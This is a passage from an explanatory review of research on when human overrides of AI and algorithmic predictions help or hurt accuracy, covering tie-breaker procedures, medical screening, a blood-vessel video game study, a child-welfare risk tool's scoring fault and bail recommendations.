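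In disagreements where the AI was right, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer just 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. By the same formulas, tie-breakers have a *d*′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for people with advice, so they were little better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They sided with the AI much more often (their *c* is about −0.31, compared with 0.63), and that accounts for nearly all the gain.

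The same rates imply that the tie-breaker procedure overrode the AI in about 12% of cases and was right in half of them, so its accuracy would be about 77%, the same as the AI's. (This implies a gain of 3.5 points over advice, not 4.45, because the pooled estimates come from separate statistical models and don't fit together exactly.) On average, organisations could have reached the same accuracy at no extra cost by accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement. Berger and colleagues recommend the tie-breaker where law or ethics requires a person to approve each decision.

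In theory it should do better than that. The procedure overrides the AI only when both people disagree with it. If everyone's errors are independent, this happens for a share *p*² of the AI's wrong answers and (1 − *p*)² of its correct ones. By the break-even ratio, the procedure beats the AI when

**(*p* / (1 − *p*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*).**

If errors were independent, two people who are each right 69% of the time would improve on any AI that is less than 83% accurate. With an AI at 77%, they would reach about 80.5%. They fall short because the errors are not independent. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, not the 69% expected under independence. People evidently got many of the same cases wrong as the AI.

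A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), found the same shortfall in six datasets, four on skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest and two on geopolitical forecasting. The procedure was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even on rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the average person. It was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

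Advice can also beat the tie-breaker. Four of the ten datasets included conditions with explanations or other extra information, 16 in all. Berger and colleagues count the tie-breaker as better in 11 of these conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. That count overstates the tie-breaker's advantage, because in three of the 11, participants saw an explanation but not the AI's prediction, so they had no recommendation to follow. In another four, the probability that the tie-breaker was better by at least one point was only 51% to 55%.

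All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance. With a tie-breaker who is right 51% of the time, the procedure's expected accuracy is only about 69%, far below the AI's 87%. The largest loss, 6 points, occurred when the display showed participants how accurate the AI was. That information probably made them more willing to take its advice, which was the best way for them to improve their accuracy.

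Berger and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether advice or the tie-breaker would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, including these conditions and separate analyses of strong and weak performers. They estimated the model's inputs from the same data, so this is a weaker test than predicting new data. But it does show that the model's simplifications, such as assuming that errors are independent, seldom change which procedure does better.

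The main drawback is that a second person had to judge 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (The paper's main results give the lower end as 22%, but its table lists 20% for the expert endoscopists.) The average is about 34 extra judgments per 100 cases, or seven to eight for each additional correct decision. The beer reviews required more than 100 extra judgments for each additional correct decision.

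The results depend heavily on who breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues divided participants into thirds by unaided accuracy, using the datasets in which the same people had worked with and without advice. When the tie-breaker came from the top third, the procedure beat advice by 17 points for first judges from the bottom third and by 5.6 points for those from the top third. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, the procedure did one to three points worse than advice, whoever had judged first. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and bring in a senior colleague only when they disagree with the AI.

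## Blood-vessel videos: why each kind of AI error needs its own count

When an AI looks for something, such as a tumour or a fraudulent payment, people can override it in two ways. They can dismiss a flag, which is right if the AI has raised a false alarm (a false positive), or reject an all-clear, which is right if the AI has missed something (a false negative). A single override rate combines the two, although one may raise accuracy while the other lowers it.

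Researchers who study alarms already keep separate counts. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that they call accepting the absence of an alarm "reliance" and acting on an alarm "compliance". *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings when many were false, though other studies found no such drop.

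### A thousand cases, sorted by prediction

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. It flags 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the negative ones. It therefore flags 80 positive cases and 90 negative ones, and clears 810 negative cases and 20 positive ones.

The AI is right in 890 cases and wrong in 110, so its overall break-even ratio is about 8. But only 80 of its 170 flags are right (47%), compared with 810 of its 830 clearances (98%). Dividing right predictions by wrong ones gives a break-even ratio of 80/90, or about 0.9, for dismissing a flag and 810/20, or about 40, for rejecting a clearance.

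To see what a person's overrides do, sort the cases by the AI's prediction first, and only then by whether it was right and whether the person followed it. Here are the results for an imaginary reviewer:

| AI prediction | Right, followed | Right, overridden | Wrong, followed | Wrong, overridden | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag (170) | 65 | 15 | 45 | 45 | +30 |
| Clearance (830) | 770 | 40 | 10 | 10 | −30 |

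She overrides 110 predictions and is right in 55 of them, so her accuracy is 89%, the same as the AI's. She gains 30 correct decisions by dismissing flags and loses 30 by rejecting clearances, but someone who saw only the totals would conclude that her overrides made no difference.

She is also better at judging clearances than flags. She is 10 times as likely to reject a wrong clearance as a right one, and only 2.7 times as likely to dismiss a wrong flag as a right one. However, her ratio for clearances is far below the break-even ratio of 40, while her ratio for flags is well above the break-even ratio of 0.9.

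When the break-even ratio is below 1, someone who dismissed flags at random would raise accuracy. Someone who dismissed all of them would be right in 900 cases, ten more than the AI, but would find no positives. Few hospitals would want that, because missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm.

### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

Suppose a miss is as bad as *k* false alarms. Dismissing a right flag creates a miss, while dismissing a wrong one removes a false alarm, so the break-even ratio for flags is multiplied by *k*. For clearances it is divided by *k*, because rejecting a wrong clearance prevents a miss and rejecting a right one only adds a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the ratios become:

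| Override | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, miss ten times as costly | The reviewer's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a flag | 0.9 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Rejecting a clearance | 40.5 | 4.1 | 10.1 |

The advice to the reviewer is now reversed. She should stop dismissing flags and keep rejecting clearances. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the AI's errors total 290 (90 false alarms and 20 misses). Her dismissed flags add 105 and her rejected clearances subtract 60, bringing the total to 335. If she had accepted every flag and still rejected the same clearances, the total would have been 230.

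Her dismissals of flags are worthwhile only if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm, and her rejections of clearances only if it is more than four times as bad. Between three and four, both do more harm than good. (The bail trial in Dane County, discussed later, makes a similar comparison of costs.)

When developers choose how readily an AI raises a flag, they are often judging which kind of error is worse. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, used an AI set to catch nearly all cases of three eye diseases, because screening programmes generally regard misses as worse than false alarms. For age-related macular degeneration, it made 358 false alarms and 67 misses. The researchers then simulated a majority vote between the AI and two retina specialists, using different pairs of specialists.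 The vote corrected 64% to 94% of the false alarms but only 3% to 30% of the misses, the errors the AI had been set to avoid.

### Flags and clearances in medical images

Breast screening provides real counts of both kinds of override. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of 220 women's mammograms. An AI had produced about half of the first readings and other radiologists the rest, and the published table combines the two groups.

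The second readers overturned 193 of 394 wrong flags and only 13 of 316 right ones, a gain of 180 correct decisions. They also overturned 20 of 52 wrong clearances and 55 of 998 right ones, a loss of 35. (The paper reports 86.6% agreement between first and second readers, but these counts give 84.0%.)

If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, both kinds of override were worthwhile in this sample. But about a fifth of the readings involved cancer, compared with the 0.6% the researchers use for ordinary screening. If the radiologists behaved the same way at that rate, rejecting the AI's clearances would cause about 120 false alarms for each cancer caught, up from fewer than three in the study.

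Flags may also need separate counts for each type of finding. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of those about benign masses.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on an AI that gave German radiologists two kinds of message. It tagged unsuspicious examinations as "normal", and it showed an alert prompting a second look when a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious.

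Among the 260,739 women screened with AI support, doctors recalled 1,905 for further tests despite a "normal" tag and found 20 cancers, or about 94 recalls without cancer for each cancer found. Alerts that radiologists accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two recalls without cancer for each cancer found.

By these figures, recalling women against a "normal" tag is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Some of these recalls weren't deliberate overrides, because for more than half of the women only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other might have questioned an examination without seeing the tag.

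Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every "normal" tag were final. Screening with AI found 17.6% more cancers than screening without it, and this advantage would shrink only to 16.7%. Recalls, which were 2.5% lower with AI, would be 15.0% lower.

The table is less complete for rejected alerts. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of them, and the women involved might have had no further tests, so any cancers could have gone undetected.

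People can be right to reject clearances even when the break-even ratio for them is high. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) covers children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. In 59 instances, most of the radiologists saw a fracture where the AI had found none, and they were right in 52. They were also right in 24 of the 27 instances where they dismissed a fracture the AI had flagged. These were majority opinions, though, which are likely to be more reliable than one radiologist's override.

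### Three AIs with the same accuracy

Unlike these medical studies, *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied the AI's errors while keeping its accuracy fixed. The participants were 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled.

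After 20 practice videos, participants judged 40 videos alone, 40 with an AI's recommendation and feedback on each answer, and a final 40 with the AI but no feedback. Half of the videos in each stage showed stalled vessels. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on exactly 30 of every 40 videos, but each participant saw one of three versions:

- The balanced version missed 5 stalls and raised 5 false alarms.
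- The cautious version rarely said "stalled". It missed 9 stalls and raised 1 false alarm.
- The eager version often said "stalled". It missed 1 stall and raised 9 false alarms.

The overall break-even ratio was 3 for every version, but the cautious AI's ratio was 11 for overriding "stalled" and 2.1 for overriding "flowing". The eager AI's ratio was 2.1 for overriding "stalled" and 11 for overriding "flowing".

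Participants were right about two thirds of the time when they worked alone. In the final stage, their accuracy was 72% with the balanced and cautious versions of the AI and 77% with the eager one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence was stronger that participants overrode more of the wrong advice from the eager AI (68%) than from the cautious one (48%). They overrode 20% of the correct advice from both.

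Inkpen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the players were already good at. Working alone, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. Most of the eager AI's errors were on flowing vessels, where players could see that it was wrong. The cautious AI made most of its errors on stalled vessels, which the players also tended to miss.

Players did not need to know the AI's weaknesses for this to happen. When the researchers asked which kind of vessel the AI got wrong more often, 33 of 52 players said it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds. Of the 16 players in the eager group who answered, only 5 correctly chose flowing vessels.

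The cautious version also shows how a total can hide opposite effects. On average, its users overrode 4.8 of its 10 wrong recommendations and 6 of its 30 correct ones, for a net loss of 1.2 correct answers. Only one of the wrong recommendations was "stalled", so at least 3.8 of the 4.8 corrective overrides were of "flowing" recommendations.

Participants' separate scores on flowing and stalled videos imply that they gained between 0.6 and 2.6 correct answers per person by overriding the AI's "flowing" recommendations, and lost between 1.8 and 3.8 by overriding its "stalled" ones. They would have been more accurate than the AI if they had accepted every "stalled" recommendation and otherwise behaved the same.

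Unequal costs change the comparison between versions as well. The last two columns here count a missed stall as 10 and a false alarm as 1:

| AI version | Errors by AI alone (of 40) | Errors by person with AI (of 40) | Cost, AI alone | Cost, person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 missed, 5 false alarms | 6.8 missed, 4.2 false alarms | 55 | 72 |
| Cautious | 9 missed, 1 false alarm | 8.0 missed, 3.2 false alarms | 91 | 83 |
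| Eager | 1 missed, 9 false alarms | 5.6 missed, 3.8 false alarms | 19 | 60 |

With the eager AI, overriding raised accuracy slightly but tripled the cost, because people dismissed many of its correct warnings. With the cautious AI, overriding lowered both accuracy and cost. The players weren't at fault, since every correct answer earned them the same number of points. But a hospital that judged the three arrangements by accuracy alone would draw the wrong conclusion about overriding in both cases.

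### Low, middle and high performers

Inkpen and colleagues divided the players into three groups by their accuracy on the 40 videos they judged alone. The results below combine all three versions of the AI, so the break-even ratio is 3.

| Group (accuracy alone) | Players | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden | Share of overrides that are right | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
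| Low (51%) | 16 | 36% | 23% | 35% | 67% |
| Middle (68%) | 33 | 60% | 23% | 47% | 74% |
| High (88%) | 9 | 80% | 9% | 74% | 88% |

Low and middle performers overrode the same share of correct advice, but the middle group did better because it caught more of the AI's errors. High performers were more than eight times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice, well above the break-even ratio, and they finished 13 points above the AI.

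Even so, the AI did not measurably help the high performers, who were just as accurate without it. Their 88% score without the AI may slightly overstate their skill, because the researchers used that same score to select them, and some of them probably got lucky. The same nine people scored 83% on the practice videos, so the AI may have helped them a little.

Of the 16 low performers, 15 improved, though on average they would have done even better by accepting every AI recommendation. In the middle group, 20 people improved, 11 got worse and 2 stayed the same. Six of the eight middle performers who used the eager AI finished above 75%, compared with 5 of 13 who used the cautious version and 2 of 12 who used the balanced one. These groups are small, but the pattern fits the explanation that people benefit most from an AI whose errors they can recognise.

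Like the car experiment, this one didn't record what people thought of a case before they saw the AI's advice on it, so it can't show how often the advice changed their minds.

### How the mix of cases changes what people catch

Both break-even ratios depend on how common positive cases are. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram that catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, the same rates as the AI in the thousand-case example. If 1% of the women have cancer, about 7% of those who test positive have it. The break-even ratio is then about 0.08 for dismissing a flag and 446 for rejecting a clearance. If half the women had cancer, the ratios would be 8 and 4.5. A doctor who moved from a screening programme to a specialist clinic could therefore need to change which predictions she questions, even if the AI and her skill stayed the same.

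People often neglect these base rates, and an AI's advice can further distort their sense of how common each outcome is. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to decide from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two AIs, answering before and after seeing the advice.

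One AI was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on about 90% dengue cases, so it predicted dengue too often. On test data the first was right 82% of the time and the second 73%, but the researchers selected 30 correct and 30 wrong predictions from each. Participants therefore saw two AIs with the same 50% accuracy but different kinds of error.

When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong first answer, participants accepted its advice 55% of the time on average with the balanced AI, but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced AI and 75% of the time with the unbalanced one.

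Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI, even when it was right. That would explain why they followed less advice of both kinds, but not why they gave up correct answers 25% of the time and corrected wrong ones only 12%. Participants may have found a correct diagnosis of dengue hard to believe after reading how rare the disease was.

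Participants still gave the unbalanced AI's advice some weight. Their odds of choosing dengue over a cold rose by more than half after they saw its advice, but fell by about a fifth after they saw the balanced AI's advice. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing any advice also shifted toward dengue with the unbalanced AI and away from it with the balanced AI.

This suggests that repeated advice changed what participants expected to see. Someone who expects dengue will probably catch fewer of the AI's false dengue diagnoses, but the researchers did not test this directly; they counted how often people chose each disease. The evidence for a change over time is also weaker than it looks, because von Felten and colleagues added that analysis after registering their plan, and their statistical model does not account for repeated answers from the same person. The cases chosen for the unbalanced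 AI also included more dengue, so some of the extra dengue answers may have been correct.

There is much more evidence that the mix of cases affects people who search images for rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. The average shift was large (1.8 standard deviations), but smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which suggests that the average is too high. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, and professionals shifted about as much as novices.

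If people who check an AI behave the same way, then as positive cases become rarer, they will dismiss more flags and reject fewer clearances, so they will catch more of the AI's false alarms and fewer of its misses.

Something similar may have affected the Stall Catchers players. The ordinary game shows four times as many flowing vessels as stalled ones. The experiment used equal numbers throughout, partly to counter any habit formed in the game, but the players still recognised flowing vessels far more often than stalled ones.

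Feedback does not necessarily help. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted more towards answering "absent" when they were told after each case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may lead people to expect nothing in the next case.

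## A child-maltreatment hotline: staff who overrode wrong risk scores more often

In the car and blood-vessel experiments, researchers chose which predictions would be wrong. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made some risk scores wrong while staff were using them to make decisions about real families.

Hotline staff take reports from teachers and others who suspect child abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including sexual abuse. For the rest, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to the home ("screening in" the call) or close the call without a visit ("screening out").

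Since August 2016, staff have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records about the people involved. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version, in which one model estimated the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the call.

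If any child's placement score was 18 or more, staff saw a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite its name, the flag was a recommendation, which staff could override by screening the call out with a supervisor's approval. Lower scores came with no recommendation, so for those the researchers could only compare how often staff screened in calls with similar scores.

### The fault

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the model could score a family with a long child-welfare history as if it had none.

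The researchers compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct data. Staff had seen right and wrong scores in their daily work without knowing which were which, so the fault created a natural experiment on how the same people responded to both. Nobody could ethically run such a trial on purpose. (Some mismatches had a more ordinary cause: details such as who was the alleged perpetrator could change after the call.)

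A later paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), covers 10,946 calls after the launch in which staff saw a score and were free to decide. The displayed score was exactly right in only 22% of them. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most of the errors were small, but many of them removed a flag:

| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
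| Correct score calls for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score does not | 41 | 8,056 |

Staff never saw 69% of the flags that they should have seen, but they saw only 41 that they shouldn't have.

### How staff responded

In the 2020 analysis of 11,802 calls, staff overrode 43% of the mistaken flags by screening the call out, compared with 34% of all flags. This is weak evidence by itself. If only about 41 flags were wrong, as in the later count, the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

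The evidence is much stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and around 30% of the others. When a call should have had a flag, staff were about equally likely to screen it in regardless of the score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

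Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they treated these calls much like others with the same displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges when people had miscalculated the recommended sentences. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

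Hotline staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's correct history in the county's database, neither of which the fault affected. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners run the tool after they have reviewed the allegations and the family's history, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). They may therefore have formed an opinion before they saw the score, though nobody recorded any such opinion.

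The tool gave staff scores without explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing staff the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

### Did staff notice the errors?

Staff could have produced much of this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong. A call worker who ignored the tool and decided from the records and the caller's account would still appear to override wrong scores more often, because correct scores summarise many of the same records and so would match her decisions better.

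Staff probably paid some attention to the tool. Among calls that should have been flagged based on their correct scores, the share staff screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But the flags can't explain most of this rise, because staff saw a flag on fewer than a third of these calls and screened them in at about the same rate with or without one. Fogliato and colleagues note that staff still saw fairly high scores for most of the calls with missing flags. They also suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general.

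A second difficulty is that families with longer records were more exposed to the fault, because a false zero makes no difference when the true count is zero. The errors were therefore not random, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from a call's other features.

The regression analysis covers 23,626 calls from before and after the launch and adjusts for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. It compares calls that should have shown the same score. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that staff screened the call in were 70% higher than when it was correct. If staff had only recognized the error and corrected for it, the odds would have been equal.

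The most likely explanation is that these families were at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. Among calls that staff screened in, the odds that the family received services or the county reopened an old case were 2.8 times as high if the displayed score had been too low. Staff seem to have recognised families who needed help, which is valuable whether or not they also noticed that the score was wrong.

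### Were the overrides right?

Both papers define a wrong score as one that differs from the recalculated score. This measures whether the software worked, not whether the prediction came true. Even a correctly calculated high score is only a probability. In a similar tool used in Colorado, the top score of 20 means a 48% chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

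The difference matters for the break-even ratio. Applying the 2020 override rates to the 2022 counts gives about 18 overrides of wrong flags and 300 of right ones. Staff were about 1.3 times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one, and the break-even ratio would be 22, so by this measure overrides would add far more errors than they corrected. But this measure counts a flag as right if the software calculated it correctly. Many of the 300 families may still not have needed an investigation, in which case staff were right to override the flag.

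We would need to know what happened to the children to settle this. The researchers had outcomes only for calls that staff screened in, where a social worker visited the family and decided whether to offer services. That decision is a useful check because investigators never see the score (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), but it is still an agency's decision and doesn't directly measure harm.

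The check supports staff who screened in calls despite a low score. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services, compared with 15% of the others. There is no such check on the flags that staff dismissed, because nobody investigated those calls. (Lending and bail decisions have the same problem of missing outcomes.)

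### Requiring a supervisor's approval

The county required call workers to get approval to dismiss a flag, but not to investigate a family with a low score. The rule makes sense if missing an endangered child is worse than an unnecessary visit, but it makes wrong flags harder to correct.

The county has since changed the rule and added a second one. By 2024, calls that scored 18 to 20 were screened in by default if the household included a child under 16. Calls that scored 12 or less were screened out by default if every child was at least seven. Staff saw a label instead of a number in both cases. Supervisors could override either default, and the county reports that they regularly did. In the tool's early days, they overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins.

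Requiring supervisors to approve overrides can raise accuracy if they block more wrong overrides than right ones. It can also deter staff from proposing overrides. Some screeners told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

Fogliato and colleagues estimate that staff were more likely to screen in a call when the fault had wrongly flagged it, and that the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. But these estimates rest on only 41 calls, and neither met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

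There is better evidence that defaults can help. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above and just below the score at which an investigation becomes the default. Children just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the call, but their parents were more likely to go to jail.

A comparison of this kind measures the effect on children whom staff investigate only because of the default. For these children, making overrides harder seems to have prevented harm. The comparison does not measure the effect on children whose calls supervisors screened out despite the default, and supervisors may have chosen those cases well.

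### Trials with and without a score

Later evaluations mostly compare staff who see a score with staff who don't. This comparison can show whether seeing a score improves decisions, but not whether staff were right to override it, since decisions might have improved even more if staff had followed every score.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that false positives and false negatives both fell after Allegheny County introduced the tool. They judged which decisions were wrong by whether children were later removed from home. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and this kind of comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. An earlier evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that accuracy may have fallen slightly for children whose calls staff screened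 out.

Two randomised trials give firmer evidence. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Little changed for children at lower risk.

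In the other trial, staff improved their decisions without following the scores more closely. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 children in a Colorado county so that the teams screening calls saw scores for only some families. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046).

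The teams investigated about 30% of families in both groups, and high scores made an investigation barely more likely, but their choice of which families to investigate improved. The model had no data on the current allegation, so a family with a long history could score 20 even if the new report was minor. Based on the meeting notes, teams seem to have talked more about custody and recent changes at home when they had a score. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where staff had recorded uncertainty in the notes.

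In this trial, teams chose not to investigate some children with the top score of 20. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above average when they could. The difference is imprecise (p = 0.07), but it suggests that seeing the score helped teams recognise which high-scoring children they could safely screen out. By that estimate, requiring teams to investigate every child with a top score would have added little.

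Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large county, in the western United States, where a technical limitation meant that teams could see risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Seeing the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families, though this effect faded over time. It had no such effect for higher-risk families.

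None of these studies let the AI decide alone. Grimon and Mills could not test this for legal reasons, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the AI's favour, that the children staff had investigated outside that 30% would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, estimated harm was slightly lower when staff decided with the score in view, unless investigations were implausibly effective. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation, but the difference in harm was not statistically significant.

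## Bail in a mid-Atlantic city: most judges' overrides raised misconduct

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge chooses jail, no one can observe whether the defendant would have committed misconduct if released, a problem similar to the one at the child-welfare hotline. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate these missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in every case and could override it for any reason.

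These judges' only legal aim in bail decisions is to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Judges may not use bail to punish anyone.

### Two scores and a recommendation

The algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It calculates both by adding up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. A new-arrest score of 6 produces a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score is. Every other combination produces a recommendation to release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

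Judges see the scores in a short report that also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial officer. They usually decide from this report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. They can release the defendant with or without conditions, order detention, or set money bail, which typically requires a 10% deposit.

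Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as released if they got out at any point before trial. A defendant who couldn't pay the deposit therefore counted as detained, even if the judge had expected them to pay it.

| Recommendation | What happened | Cases | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released (followed) | 28,208 | 14% |
| Release | Detained (override) | 3,784 | Unknown |
| Detain | Released (override) | 3,142 | 29% |
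| Detain | Detained (followed) | 2,721 | Unknown |

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

### What detention hides

A defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a new crime in the city, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Outcomes are missing for 6,505 people, including everyone judges detained against the recommendation. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

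Without an assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. One option is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. But if judges chose well when deciding whom to release, the people they detained were riskier than the score suggested, and this assumption would make the algorithm look better than it is.

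Of the defendants whom judges released against the recommendation, 71% committed no misconduct, so by a simple count those overrides were right. For half of all 6,926 overrides to be right, about a third of the defendants detained against the recommendation would have had to commit misconduct if released, more than twice the 14% rate among those released as recommended.

But a simple count of errors gives each kind equal weight, however harmful it is. It would also favour releasing everyone, because most defendants commit no misconduct, even among those the algorithm recommends detaining.

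### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Judges override the algorithm for two reasons. A judge may want to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or she may think it is wrong about which people are risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her skill at prediction.

Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates the two. The algorithm can match any judge's release rate by releasing defendants in order of risk score, lowest first, until it has released the same share. A judge who is only more lenient than the recommendation follows the same order but releases more people, so her misconduct rate equals the algorithm's at that release rate. If her rate is lower, she has ranked the defendants better than the algorithm did.

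Here are three imaginary judges who each see 1,000 similar defendants. The algorithm's rates are those Angelova and colleagues estimated for this city.

| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Algorithm at the same release rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 950 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0 |
| Baker | 800 | 14.5% | 13.0% | +1.5 |
| Clark | 950 | 13.0% | 14.5% | −1.5 |

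Adams and Baker have the same misconduct rate, but Baker jails 150 more people to get it. If she had released the 800 people with the lowest scores, 104 of them would have committed misconduct instead of 116. Clark is as lenient as Adams but better at choosing whom to release.

If judges followed the algorithm's recommendations, they would release 84.5% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 13.8%. Compared with that rate, Adams would look worse than the algorithm, even though she agrees completely with its predictions about who is risky.

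At a fixed release rate, the misconduct rate also determines accuracy. Let *R* be the share of defendants released, *M* the misconduct rate among them, and *q* the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The correct decisions are the released people who behave, *R*(1 − *M*), and the detained people who would not have, *q* − *RM*. Together they give

**accuracy = *R* + *q* − 2*RM*.**

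*R* and *q* are the same for the judge and the algorithm, so only *M* can make their results differ. The 2 is there because each wrongly released person takes the place of someone harmless, who goes to jail instead.

The method doesn't show whether a judge's release rate is too high or too low. That depends on how much misconduct a city will accept to keep people out of jail.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) had already compared an algorithm with judges in New York City. In its simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. The judges worked without the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show whether judges who see a recommendation improve on it.

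### Estimating the missing outcomes

Defendants arrested at about the same time and place get a judge almost at random, depending on who is on shift. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, and lenient judges' cases can help to show what would have happened to the people whom strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used this in three steps:

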